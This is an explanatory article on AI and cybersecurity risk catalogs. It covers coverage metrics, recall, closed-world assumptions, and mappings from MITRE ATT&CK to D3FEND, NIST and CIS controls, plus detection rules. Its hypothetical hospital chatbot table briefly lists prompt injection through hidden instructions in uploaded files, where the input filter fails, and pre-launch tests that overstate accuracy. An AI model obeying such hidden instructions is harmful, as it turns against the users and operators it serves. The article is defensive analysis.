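# Finding AI Risks That No Cataloged Mitigation Addresses

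## Catalogs of risks and mitigations, and three kinds of gap

A risk catalog is a maintained list of things that can go wrong in a field, with a definition for each. Organizations often keep their own version, called a risk register, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a repository of all risks and their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. Companion catalogs list mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk's likelihood or severity. Both kinds of catalog are fairly new in AI, and the links between them are newer. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) gathers 831 mitigations from 13 documents, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) responds to MIT's call for a systematic mapping between such mitigations and the risks they address.

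An obvious use of such a mapping is to look for risks that have no mitigation. Even if every risk in the catalog has one, gaps may remain. A listed mitigation might not work, and the catalog might omit some risks, which no search of its entries will find.

### Two lists joined by links

A risk-to-mitigation graph consists of a list of risks, a list of mitigations, and links between them. A link means somebody judged that the mitigation addresses the risk. Each risk or mitigation can have several links. The catalog's schema is the set of rules for which kinds of entries and links it can hold.

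*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a working graph of this kind, built at IBM Research. It links nine existing lists of AI risks to one another and to mitigations, which IBM calls risk controls. A user describes a planned application, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives them advice. A language model selects the risks that seem to apply, and the user reviews the selection. If the user clicks on "Confabulation", the term for a model making things up, the screen shows a small network of related risks from other lists, controls that address confabulation, and tests that measure it.

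Vejsbjerg and colleagues define a risk control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and they count a detector as one. So a control that their graph links to a risk may "address" it by preventing the problem, or only by alerting somebody when it happens.

The usual summary of such a graph is its coverage:

coverage = (listed risks with at least one linked mitigation) ÷ (all listed risks)

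Each risk counts as either having a mitigation or not, so a risk with one doubtful mitigation adds as much to the total as a risk with six good ones.

### ATT&CK, the model for many of these catalogs

Much of the practice of counting links comes from computer security, particularly from ATT&CK, a catalog of attacker behavior that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013 and published in 2015. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain its two main levels in *MITRE ATT&CK*. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, such as staying inside a network after breaking in. A technique is how the attacker reaches that goal, such as scheduling a task that restarts the malicious program. Entries mostly describe behavior from publicly reported incidents, though MITRE also accepts some techniques from researchers who attack systems to test them.

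*MITRE ATT&CK* (Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri, 2023), a survey of research that uses the ATT&CK catalog, traces the WannaCry ransomware through eight tactics. The ransomware looks through files and directories (Discovery), moves to other machines (Lateral Movement), and finally encrypts the victim's data (Impact). For one step, WannaCry's use of an encrypted channel to communicate, the survey lists two mitigations that ATT&CK links to it: network intrusion prevention and the inspection of encrypted traffic.

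The part of ATT&CK that covers corporate networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique) and 44 mitigations as of the October 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a separate and more detailed catalog of defenses.

### Three ways to have a gap

An unlinked risk is in the catalog but has no mitigation linked to it. This is the gap people usually have in mind, and anyone with a copy of the graph can list every case in a few seconds. Security teams do something similar when they compare ATT&CK's techniques with their own defenses. Strom and colleagues call this a defensive gap assessment and recommend it for deciding where to spend money.

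Coverage is nominal when a mitigation is linked to a risk but is weak, untested or not in use. Strom and colleagues give an example from detection. Intruders often run a small Windows program, ipconfig.exe, to learn how a network is set up. A team that logs every use of the program might mark the technique as covered. But an intruder can get the same information from a PowerShell command, which the log won't record, so the mark is misleading about the technique as a whole. MITRE says only that the field linking a mitigation to techniques lists those it "potentially" covers. Strom and colleagues also ask organizations whether their definition of coverage includes any test that the defenses work.

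An unrepresented risk is a real risk with no entry in the catalog. Sometimes nobody has added one. Most security incidents never become public, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge, so a catalog of observed behavior will tend to lag behind what attackers do in private. In other cases the schema has no place for the risk, which is harder to fix because the maintainers have to change the schema before anyone can add the entry.

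ATT&CK itself once had a structural gap of this kind. Its early tactics followed intruders who want to steal information, and MITRE added the Impact tactic only in 2019 to cover attackers who want to destroy data or shut systems down. WannaCry had spread around the world in 2017, so for about two years the catalog covered how it moved through a network but had no tactic for its encryption of victims' files. A company could have put a working mitigation beside every technique in the 2018 edition without considering what to do if an attacker encrypted all its files.

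### One example, three percentages

An imaginary hospital wants to use the symptom-checking chatbot. Its staff list five risks and find mitigations for four of them. The table also includes two facts the staff do not know: one of the four mitigations fails, and their list omits two real risks.

| Risk | In the catalog? | Linked mitigation | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot invents medical facts | Yes | Check of answers against a reference text | Yes |
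| Chatbot reveals patient records | Yes | Limits on data access | Yes |
| Advice is worse for some groups of patients | Yes | Regular review and correction by group | Yes |
| Chatbot obeys instructions hidden in uploaded files | Yes | Input filter | No |
| Chatbot goes offline in an emergency | Yes | None | |
| Nurses stop checking the chatbot's advice | No | | |
| Tests before launch overstate its accuracy | No | | |

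The catalog's coverage is 4 of 5, or 80%. If the staff tested their mitigations they would find that the input filter fails, and sound coverage would drop to 3 of 5, or 60%. Counted against all seven real risks, it is 3 of 7, or 43%. (This assumes that nothing already in place happens to deal with the two unlisted risks. A hospital can be lucky in this way, but it would not know.)

The staff can calculate only the 80% from the catalog itself. To get the 60% they have to test their mitigations, and to get the 43% they have to know what they left out. The coverage figure reflects only one of the problems in the table, the unlinked risk of an emergency outage.

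The coverage figure can also fall when the list improves. If an employee notices the two missing risks and adds them, reported coverage drops from 80% to 57% (4 of 7), although the hospital is no less safe and probably a bit safer. If someone carelessly deletes the outage from the list, coverage rises to 100%. A manager whose target is a high percentage therefore has some reason to prefer a short list.

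The last row of the table concerns evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. A benchmark is narrower, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a fixed set of test items against which testers score a model's outputs. Tests can overstate a chatbot's accuracy without any attacker, through honest error or malpractice by the people who run them. Every technique in ATT&CK is something an adversary does, so if the hospital had copied its schema from ATT&CK, the employee who noticed this risk would have had no place to record it.

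### Coverage and recall

Coverage leaves out a quantity that researchers who study large databases of facts call recall. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define it as the number of facts of some kind that a database holds, divided by the number that are true in the world. If Marie Curie won 37 awards and the database lists two, its recall for her awards is 2 in 37, or about 5%. They also warn that researchers use "coverage", "completeness" and "recall" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. The distinction matters here because coverage is a fraction of the risks on the list, while recall is a fraction of all the risks that exist.

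The hospital's list has a recall of 5 in 7, or 71%. Multiply that by the 60% of listed risks with a working mitigation and the result is the 43% from before:

5/7 × 3/5 = 3/7

Of the two factors, better mitigations raise only the 3/5. The 5/7 improves only when somebody finds new risks. Razniewski and colleagues similarly distinguish missing entities, such as a physicist absent from a database, from missing statements about an entity the database already has, such as an award a listed physicist won. In their terms, an unrepresented risk is a missing entity, and a missing link is a missing statement.

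Recall, however, makes sense only if there is a definite number of things to find. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the problem with Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. Risks are harder to count than awards for the same reason. "Chatbot reveals patient records" could be one risk or a dozen, depending on whether a leak through a billing system is a separate entry from a leak in conversation. I can be sure of the seven in the example only because the hospital is invented. For a real hospital, two competent people would probably draw up lists of different lengths.

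Coverage has a milder form of the same problem. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly because some techniques were very broad and others very narrow, yet each counted as one. In the design Strom and colleagues set out, a technique inherits the mitigations of its sub-techniques, so a broad technique can appear linked to a mitigation because one of its variants is. The same set of defenses can therefore still cover a different percentage of the 227 techniques than of the 479 sub-techniques.

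### What a missing link means

A risk with no linked mitigation may have none, or it may have one that nobody recorded. The hospital's catalog links no mitigation to "Chatbot goes offline in an emergency", but a good one may already exist, such as a telephone line staffed by a nurse. The graph is identical in both cases, so it can't show whether the hospital needs to invent a mitigation or record an existing one.

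The logician Raymond Reiter named the two readings. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) uses an airline timetable as an example. If the database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is absent as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

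The closed-world reading saves a lot of writing because a catalog can leave out every pair in which the mitigation doesn't help against the technique. ATT&CK's 227 techniques and 44 mitigations for corporate networks make nearly 10,000 possible pairs. But Reiter pointed out that leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain". While an airline has that knowledge of its own flights, it is much less clear that anybody knows all the mitigations for a given AI risk.

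The strict open-world reading is not usable on its own either. In another of Reiter's examples, a small database records which teachers teach which students, and the question is who does not teach student B. Under the open-world assumption there is no answer, because a teacher not recorded as teaching B might still do so. The question "which risks have no mitigation?" has the same form, so a strictly open-world catalog can never identify an unmitigated risk. Anyone who looks for gaps in a graph has therefore made a closed-world assumption, usually without saying so.

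ATT&CK leans toward the closed-world assumption. Strom and colleagues explain that some techniques may be impossible to mitigate, and that the catalog documents this by linking no mitigation to them. When a technique has no linked mitigation, however, a reader cannot tell whether MITRE's editors looked hard and found none or no contributor has submitted one yet.

Razniewski and colleagues describe compromises in which people treat some parts of a database as closed and leave the rest open. One popular rule assumes that if a database holds at least one fact of a given type about something, it holds them all. Under this rule, a single listed award means there were no others, but an empty field doesn't show whether there were any. The rule often works for biographical facts, but it is nearly useless for risk catalogs because the entries that matter are those with no listed mitigation, and it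 can't show whether their lists are complete.

A better fit is what they call a completeness assertion, an explicit statement by the curators that some part of the database is complete. For the hospital, it might be a note beside the outage saying that two engineers searched for mitigations in March and found none. The note would make the missing link evidence about whether mitigations existed as of March, when otherwise it would mostly reflect how much data the staff had entered. A similar note for the whole list of risks would be much harder to write honestly, because the engineers would have to rule out risks that nobody had yet thought to describe.

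## How attack techniques are linked to defenses

The meaning of a missing link depends on how people make the links. Computer security has three established ways to make them. MITRE's editors attach general mitigations to the techniques in ATT&CK. Analysts at a MITRE research center match techniques to the controls in a government standard, or to the security features of cloud products. The curators of D3FEND describe attacks and defenses separately, and software infers a link where both act on the same digital object, such as a file.

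Brute force, the repeated guessing of passwords, appears in all three, so it makes a convenient example.

### Mitigations inside ATT&CK

Until 2019, each technique in Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK for corporate networks, had its own free-text advice. A defense such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, might appear under several techniques, and a reader had to search the advice for every technique to find them all. In July 2019, MITRE grouped similar pieces of advice into 40 mitigation objects. Multi-factor authentication became one entry with its own page, a list of the techniques it applies to, and a note on how it applies to each.

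The change made it possible to count the links, and the editors also removed mitigations that did not directly apply to a behavior. They dropped application whitelisting, which lets only approved programs run, from quite a few techniques because it had been included as a "mitigation of last resort". A company that measured its coverage before and after that month could have seen the figure fall without any change to its defenses.

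The list has grown only slightly since then, to 44 entries in October 2026 for more than 700 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE counts 53 mitigations in its much smaller matrix for industrial control systems, such as the equipment that runs power stations, which has 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques. Enterprise mitigations are therefore broad categories, and most of the useful detail is in the notes on the links between mitigations and techniques.

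MITRE's *Brute Force* (2017), an entry that the editors last changed in May 2026, has four mitigations:

- Account Use Policies: lock an account after a certain number of failed logins.
- Multi-factor Authentication: ask for more than a password, especially on services that face the internet.
- Password Policies: follow the guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute.
- User Account Management: reset accounts whose details have appeared in a known breach.

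According to the first note, an attacker who guesses passwords for many accounts can lock all their owners out if the lockout policy is too strict.

The same entry shows how differently MITRE documents attacks and defenses. It lists 25 attack groups, campaigns and pieces of software that have used brute force or can do so, with a reference for each. The notes on mitigations have three references in total: Microsoft's templates for restricting access, an article on blocking anonymous traffic with the login service Okta, and the NIST guidelines. These help an administrator set up a defense, but MITRE cites no measurement of how often any of the four mitigations works. This matters little for a lockout, which clearly slows down guessing, but for less obvious pairings of attack and defense, the reader is relying on the editors' judgment.

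### Entries that record a gap on purpose

ATT&CK usually leaves a technique blank when no mitigation is possible. For a few techniques, however, the editors have written the gap down.

Entry M0816 in the industrial matrix, "Mitigation Limited or Not Effective", covers techniques that are hard to prevent because they abuse normal features of a system. As of May 2026, MITRE's *Mitigation Limited or Not Effective* (2020) linked it to six techniques and gave a reason for each. One is Screen Capture, in which an attacker copies what is on an operator's display. Preventing it may require disabling operating system functions that other critical applications need. Another is Network Connection Enumeration, where the attacker probably uses common tools such as netstat. Two more involve the I/O image, a controller's working copy of its inputs and outputs. For these, MITRE suggests protecting the assets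 and processes that lead to the technique.

Enterprise has M1055, "Do Not Mitigate", for cases in which a mitigation might increase the risk of compromise. It applies to Execution Guardrails, a technique in which attackers restrict their malware to run only on the intended target. MITRE's *Do Not Mitigate* (2019) advises against preventing this because the restriction may protect everyone else. MITRE instead recommends stopping the attacker's tools earlier or looking for malicious behavior afterwards. It also links the entry to two sub-techniques. In one, Environmental Keying, malware derives a decryption key from some property of the target's machine. MITRE adds that preventing this is unlikely to be feasible anyway, because attackers have no standard set of properties to choose from.

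Both entries, M0816 and M1055, are close to the completeness assertions that Razniewski and colleagues recommend, since they record that somebody considered the question. But ATT&CK stores them as mitigations. MITRE's *Do Not Mitigate (M1055)* data file labels Execution Guardrails as "mitigated by Do Not Mitigate". A script that counts every technique with at least one mitigation will therefore report Execution Guardrails as covered, so a meaningful count has to exclude both entries.

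The gap in a third entry, M1056 "Pre-compromise", is harder to detect. MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations* describes the entry as a category for any mitigation that applies before an attacker gets in, which sounds like an ordinary defense. It is linked to Acquire Access, a technique in which attackers buy or otherwise obtain a way into a victim's network. According to the note on that link, as copied in Y-Security's *M1056 Pre-compromise*, preventive controls cannot easily mitigate the technique. A script would have to read the notes as well as the mitigation names to find gaps like this one.

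### Matching techniques to a government standard

Many organizations base their security on a standard such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE center that works with member companies, links those controls to techniques in ATT&CK, so an organization can look up which techniques its existing controls should affect. The center's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* reports over 6,300 links.

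Analysts do not compare every control with every technique from scratch. The procedure in *Mapping Methodology* uses ATT&CK's own mitigations as a bridge, and for brute force it would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst reads a mitigation, in this case Account Use Policies.
2. The analyst reads each technique that ATT&CK links to it, including the note under Brute Force about locking accounts after failed logins.
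3. The analyst searches the standard for controls that match the mitigation's intent and are relevant to the technique. A good candidate is AC-7, "Unsuccessful Logon Attempts", which deals with lockouts and delays after failed logons.
4. The analyst checks the candidates against the project's scope and records the final links, such as one from AC-7 to T1110, ATT&CK's number for brute force.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a mapping that links AC-7 to brute force with the label "Protects". Several other controls have the same label, including AC-5, "Separation of Duties". The lockout in AC-7 directly hinders password guessing. Separation of duties, which divides sensitive tasks among several people, does little to stop the guessing and mainly limits what one stolen account can do. The notes column is blank for both controls, so the mapping doesn't show that one link is much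 more direct than the other.

*Mapping Methodology* deliberately defines no degrees of effectiveness, so a control is either mapped or not mapped. A link means that the control "may prevent" the technique. A lockout after five failed attempts and one after 500 would get the same link, although the second gives an attacker a hundred times as many guesses. But the Center's analysts cannot know which limit a given company has set, and they offer the mapping as a foundation for that company's own risk decisions.

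The evidence for the link is an expert's reading of a technique's description and a control's text. MITRE (2022) maps a different set of NIST controls, for cyber resiliency, to ATT&CK, and describes the effects it lists as "testable hypotheses" for penetration or adversarial testing. The report also assumes that the organization has tailored, implemented and used each control properly. It seems right to treat the link for AC-7 with the same caution.

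### Scores for cloud products

Analysts can be more specific when they assess a particular product. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* describes how they list the security features of a platform such as Amazon's AWS, read each feature's documentation, choose the techniques it can mitigate, and then score the feature. The scores fall into three categories, depending on whether the feature protects against a technique, detects it, or responds once it has succeeded. The table summarizes the rules in the Center's *Scoring Rubric*.

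| | Minimal | Partial | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Covers little of the behavior | Medium to high coverage, but acts only every few hours or days | High coverage, in seconds or a few minutes |
| Detect | Low or uncertain coverage | Medium to high coverage, but slow or of doubtful accuracy | High coverage, fast, with few false alarms or misses |
| Respond | Gives an analyst more information | Contains the attack, for example by quarantining a file | Removes the threat, for example by deleting malware |

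Coverage here means how much of one technique's behavior a feature deals with, not the share of techniques that have a defense. A feature with low coverage usually gets a minimal score, however fast or accurate it is. If a feature works very well against one sub-technique but does nothing about most of the others, its score for the parent technique should also be minimal. This is stricter than ATT&CK's practice, in which a technique inherits the mitigations of its sub-techniques.

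The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scored a set of security recommendations in Microsoft Defender for Cloud and rated their protection against brute force as minimal. One recommends that administrators require SSH keys, which are cryptographic credentials, for logins to Linux machines. An attacker then has no password to guess, but the score is minimal because this applies only to Linux. The analysts capped some other scores at partial because the product only makes recommendations, which somebody still has to follow.

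These written reasons are better than a blank notes column, partly because they let a reader disagree. The product also recommends making the main file system of a container (a packaged application) read-only. The analysts scored this advice as minimal against Cron, a technique in which attackers schedule malicious tasks, because it is only a recommendation and applies only to containers. They scored it as partial against Local Account, in which attackers create an account on a machine. The advice is limited to containers in both cases, and the comments do not explain why the scores differ. The rubric leaves some decisions to the assessor, so other analysts might well have produced different scores.

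Under the rubric, assessors should also be careful with minimal scores for sub-techniques. If a feature technically mitigates a sub-technique but nobody would use it for that purpose in practice, they should leave the link out. This keeps silly links out of the mapping, but a blank could then mean that the feature helps a little in a way the assessor thought impractical, not only that it does nothing against the sub-technique.

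### Keeping the links current

A mapping starts to go out of date when ATT&CK changes, which happens twice a year, or when the standards and products it covers change. Bergeron (2024), the Center's chief mappings architect, described its backlog in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*. The AWS mapping still used version 9 of ATT&CK, which was more than three years old. Between versions 9 and 16, MITRE added 107 techniques and modified 480.

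The Center took less than six weeks to update the AWS mapping. Six other mappings still needed updating, including those for Microsoft's Azure, Google's cloud and SP 800-53, and the Center planned to release one update every six weeks. At that pace, updating all seven takes about ten months, during which ATT&CK will probably change at least once more. Bergeron says that organizations find it costly to update their mappings ad hoc, and seven of the Center's members, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined the project to share the work.

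As of June 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's page for brute force under ATT&CK 19.1 listed no SP 800-53 controls. Its only entries came from VERIS, a vocabulary for describing security incidents. The SP 800-53 control AC-7 still limited failed logons, but the published links between brute force and SP 800-53 were for an earlier version of ATT&CK. A user who chose the newest version could therefore mistake a delay in updating the links for a missing defense.

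### Inferred links in D3FEND

D3FEND is designed to avoid judging each pair of attack and defense by hand. *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* describes how Kaloroumakis and Smith built it at MITRE with funding from the US Department of Defense. They wanted a catalog that explained how a defense works as well as which threat it claims to address. Vendors' marketing material rarely gave enough engineering detail, so they reviewed more than 500 patents.

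At first the team had a list of questions for each document, including how an attacker could get around the technology it described. Answering them all took too long, and many documents did not contain the answers. But the team noticed that the kind of data a technology takes in is a good guide to how it works, which led to D3FEND's central idea, the digital artifact.

A digital artifact is a digital object, such as a file, that an attacker or defender interacts with. Curators record which artifacts each attack technique involves and how it uses them, for example by producing, executing or accessing them. They do the same for defenses. The artifacts form a hierarchy from specific to general.

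Suppose an attacker alters the configuration file of a background service on a Linux machine. In the hierarchy Kaloroumakis and Smith give, that file belongs to the class of service configuration files. Above that class come system configuration files, then configuration files of any kind, and at the top simply files. Suppose also that a defense called File Analysis has a recorded relationship with files in general. The software can then follow this path:

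attack technique → accesses → service configuration file → is a kind of → file ← analyzes ← File Analysis

The inferred link suggests that File Analysis may be relevant to the attack, although no person has compared the two. The hierarchy lets a user choose how broadly to search. A search for defenses that involve files will return a long list, while a search for defenses that involve the configuration files of background services will return a shorter and probably more useful one.

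Recording the artifacts for each attack and defense takes much less work than judging every pair. With 200 attacks and 200 defenses, judging every pair would take 40,000 decisions, while recording artifacts means describing 400 entries. When curators add an attack, its links to existing defenses follow automatically. This method can also find pairs that nobody had thought of.

But the inference shows only that an attack and a defense involve the same kind of object. In the Linux example, File Analysis might be a scan for known viruses. The attacker's altered configuration file contains no virus, only a line that makes the service start a different program, so the scan would not flag it. A better scanner might detect the change an hour too late, or be unable to distinguish it from an administrator's legitimate edit. Until someone tests the defense by making such a change on a machine running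 it, the link is a reasonable guess about where to look for protection.

MITRE's D3FEND page *Brute Force* lists the links under the heading "Inferred Relationships". The change log in MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* described the inference features as experimental when the team introduced them in 2021. Kaloroumakis and Smith reported positive feedback from MITRE's own experts but wrote that the model still needed further validation through successful use in practice.

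Their use of patents raises a separate doubt. They note that about 40% of patented inventions in the United States go unused, and that companies hold around half of those to block competitors or to bargain with. D3FEND catalogs defensive approaches whether or not anyone uses them. This helps inventors looking for ideas, but a security team may find a promising countermeasure there that no product offers.

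### What each method leaves blank

MITRE (2020) defines an ATT&CK mitigation as something that can prevent a technique from working or from having the outcome the attacker wants. The catalog lists detection methods separately and does not count them as mitigations. The October 2026 release has 703 detection strategies for Enterprise and 706 techniques and sub-techniques combined. Anyone who checks only the mitigations will therefore see no defense listed for a technique that defenders can reliably detect but cannot prevent.

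The SP 800-53 mapping inherits these gaps. Its analysts link controls to techniques through ATT&CK's mitigations, so the method cannot link a control to a technique that has no mitigation, even if the standard contains one that would help. Techniques added since the last update are also unmapped. The cloud mappings do not depend on ATT&CK's mitigations, but they have gaps where a platform offers no suitable feature or an assessor judged the feature impractical.

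MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings*, a table that the D3FEND team compiled by hand, lists no D3FEND counterpart for 7 of 42 Enterprise mitigations, including user training, threat intelligence programs, data backup, and "Do Not Mitigate." It lists three counterparts for Account Use Policies, including Account Locking. The gaps mostly come from D3FEND's requirement that techniques involve digital artifacts. A policy requiring strong passwords qualifies because it changes how an organization configures its computers, but training employees to recognize fraudulent emails does not, because it acts on people.

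Until January 2022, D3FEND's website also hid some of its gaps, because a page about an attack showed an artifact only if D3FEND had a defense associated with it. The team then changed the pages to show all of the attack's artifacts.

The inference can also err in the other direction, by suggesting a defense where none should be listed. If Execution Guardrails and some blocking defense involved the same artifact, the software could propose that defense, even though ATT&CK's editors advise against preventing the technique. The shared artifact doesn't show that interfering with the technique might put other people's machines at risk.

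Users also fill in missing links between attacks and defenses. In *ISADM*, Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025) combine ATT&CK and D3FEND in a method for financial technology companies. They acknowledge that some attack techniques have no direct D3FEND countermeasure, and in those cases their analysts use the "closest match plus analyst judgment". This is sensible for a company that has to respond to the attack. But unless the analysts mark the approximate matches, a later reader who counts the links will not know which techniques had no direct countermeasure.

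## How security teams measure coverage

Several organizations count the links between attacks and defenses and publish the results as percentages. Some count written requirements that could help against an attack, and others count detection rules in commercial products. Both call the result coverage, although a requirement may address a technique that no detection rule covers, or the reverse.

### Scoring individual controls

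*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) examines which controls an organization should adopt first. It uses links between SP 800-53 and ATT&CK that analysts at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense made through ATT&CK's own mitigations. The data covers 298 controls, the 188 techniques in version 10 of ATT&CK, and the techniques that MITRE had recorded for 669 adversaries (125 attacker groups and 544 malware families).

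Their simplest measure is technique coverage, the number of techniques that one control can mitigate. Control redundancy is the average number of other controls that can mitigate each of those techniques. Rahman and Williams illustrate redundancy with three controls and three techniques:

| Control | Techniques it mitigates | Technique coverage | Control redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
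| B | 2 and 3 | 2 | (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

Control A has the lowest redundancy because no other control works against technique 1. An organization that uses A should make sure A does not fail. But the average can hide this dependence. If ten other controls worked against technique 2, A's redundancy would rise to 5, even though A would still be the only control that works against technique 1.

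Rahman and Williams also estimate the risk that each technique poses:

risk = likelihood × severity

Likelihood is the share of adversaries who use the technique. Severity depends on C, the number of tactics whose techniques adversaries use together with it:

severity = C × e^(−h/8)

The value h is the average of 1 minus the probability of each of these combinations. In their example, two groups both run commands through a built-in interpreter such as PowerShell, so that technique has a likelihood of 1. The groups combine it with techniques from four other tactics, each with a probability of 0.5, so h is 0.5, severity is 4 × e^(−0.5/8) = 3.76, and risk is also 3.76. Only one of the groups uses phishing, and it always combines phishing with techniques from a single tactic, so phishing has a likelihood of 0.5, a severity of 1 and a risk of 0.5. A control that mitigates both techniques gets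 credit for the sum of their risks, 4.26.

Since h is never more than 1, the exponential term can lower severity by at most 12%, so the score is close to a plain count of tactics. It measures how versatile a technique is but not how much damage it does. Rahman and Williams suggest that an organization could recalculate the risks for its own key assets.

### What the SP 800-53 counts show

Of the 298 controls, 101 can mitigate at least one technique, and the other 197 have no linked technique. Of the 188 techniques, 135 have at least one control and 53 have none, so coverage is 72%.

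Rahman and Williams scored the 101 controls on six measures and used a clustering algorithm to group those with similar scores. One cluster of 20 controls can mitigate 134 of the 135 techniques. The other 81 can mitigate 111 techniques, but the 20 already cover all but one of these, so an organization that had the 20 would mostly gain additional defenses against the same techniques by adopting the rest.

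Some of the 53 techniques without a control are common. System Information Discovery, in which an intruder looks up details of the machine, appears in the records of 42% of the adversaries, and searching through files and directories appears in 36%. On average, about a quarter of an adversary's techniques have no control.

In Discovery, the tactic of learning about a system after breaking in, 19 of the 29 techniques are uncovered. All seven techniques in Resource Development, in which attackers prepare what they need for an attack, are also uncovered. Rahman and Williams recommend new controls for Discovery but consider controls for Resource Development infeasible in practice because attackers do this work on their own equipment. Each uncovered technique reduces coverage by the same amount, whether or not a control for it is feasible.

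Rahman and Williams count a control as mitigating a technique if it helps detect an attack, protect against it or recover from it. The Center's links between controls and techniques don't show how much a control helps, so Rahman and Williams caution that it may mitigate a technique only partially, or only in combination with other controls. System Monitoring has the highest coverage, at 120 techniques. But they point out that a company might monitor its desktop computers and not its mobile devices, so an attacker could still run malicious commands on the mobile devices.

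The same caveat makes redundancy hard to interpret. Unsecured Credentials, in which attackers look for carelessly stored passwords, has 35 controls. The redundancy measure treats these as alternatives, but Rahman and Williams also say that an organization may need to combine several of them to stop the technique. If so, the failure of one control could matter a great deal despite the high score.

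### The 86% figure from CIS

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, publishes a shorter standard. Its 18 Controls contain 153 more specific actions, called Safeguards, such as establishing a process for configuring systems securely. In version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model, CIS (2021) reported that the Controls defend against about 86% of ATT&CK's techniques and sub-techniques.

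The figure comes from a mapping to version 8.2 of ATT&CK, according to CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense*. The analysts looked at the techniques under each ATT&CK mitigation and CIS says they included only those that a Safeguard could mitigate or detect. They also used Verizon's annual report on data breaches to choose five common types of attack, including ransomware, and listed the techniques that make up each one. The results, as CIS reports them, were:

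| | Basic Safeguards only | All Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK | 74% | 86% |
| Those used in the five common types of attack | 77% | 91% |
| Those used in ransomware attacks | 78% | 92% |

CIS recommends starting with the basic Safeguards, which are the cheapest and easiest to put in place. They make up most of the total in every row.

CIS says the Controls are "effective at defending against 86%" of the catalog, which is more than the method can support. The analysts judged whether a Safeguard could help against each technique, but did not measure how often attacks failed on systems that had it.

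The 86% is not directly comparable with other coverage figures. CIS (2020) reported about 83% in the first version of the model, but that was a share of techniques, while the 2021 mapping included sub-techniques. The rise of three percentage points is therefore no evidence that the defenses improved. Similarly, the 72% for SP 800-53 does not mean that NIST's controls protect less, because that study used a later version of ATT&CK, left out sub-techniques, and relied on different analysts' judgments.

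These percentages no longer describe the current catalog, which has grown from 188 techniques in version 10 to 227 in October 2026. CIS planned to release version 3.0 of its model in 2026. According to CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), the main addition is the stage of an attack at which each Safeguard stops the adversary. This could help a company tell whether its defenses all depend on catching an intruder at the same stage. The announcement gives no new coverage percentage.

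A new project also maps the security capabilities in the CIS Controls to ATT&CK, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's page *ATT&CK Integration into VERIS V1*. The mapping's intended uses include assessing coverage and finding gaps.

### Coverage by detection rules

An endpoint detection product records activity on laptops and servers, and a detection rule is a search through those records for signs of an attack. Vendors usually tag each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to detect. A product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules has that technique's tag.

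In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues tested whether ATT&CK coverage is a sound measure of security. They collected detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK. Carbon Black covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk 52% and Elastic 48%. Sigma, a public collection of rules that anyone can contribute to, covered 79%.

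A rule tagged with a technique may detect only one form of it. For example, one Carbon Black rule tagged Indicator Removal looks for attackers using the Windows program wevtutil.exe to erase logs, but attackers can carry out that technique in other ways. About a tenth of the techniques have only one rule in a given product, while Carbon Black has 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, in which attackers use trusted system programs to run malicious code. Each technique counts once toward coverage, regardless of how many rules it has.

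Many of the rules also produce alerts that analysts are unlikely to look at first. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score based on how likely an alert is to indicate an attack and how much damage the attack could do. When Virkud and colleagues removed the low- and medium-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black has no risk score, so they filtered its rules by severity instead, and its coverage fell only from 55% to 46%.

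The vendors estimate the scores themselves, and a low-risk rule can still help someone already investigating a suspicious machine. But a buyer who reads "52% coverage" probably doesn't expect half of it to depend on alerts the vendor considers less important.

### Why some techniques have no rule

Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques and its advice on detecting them, and agreed on likely reasons why 51 of them had no rule, with more than one reason for some.

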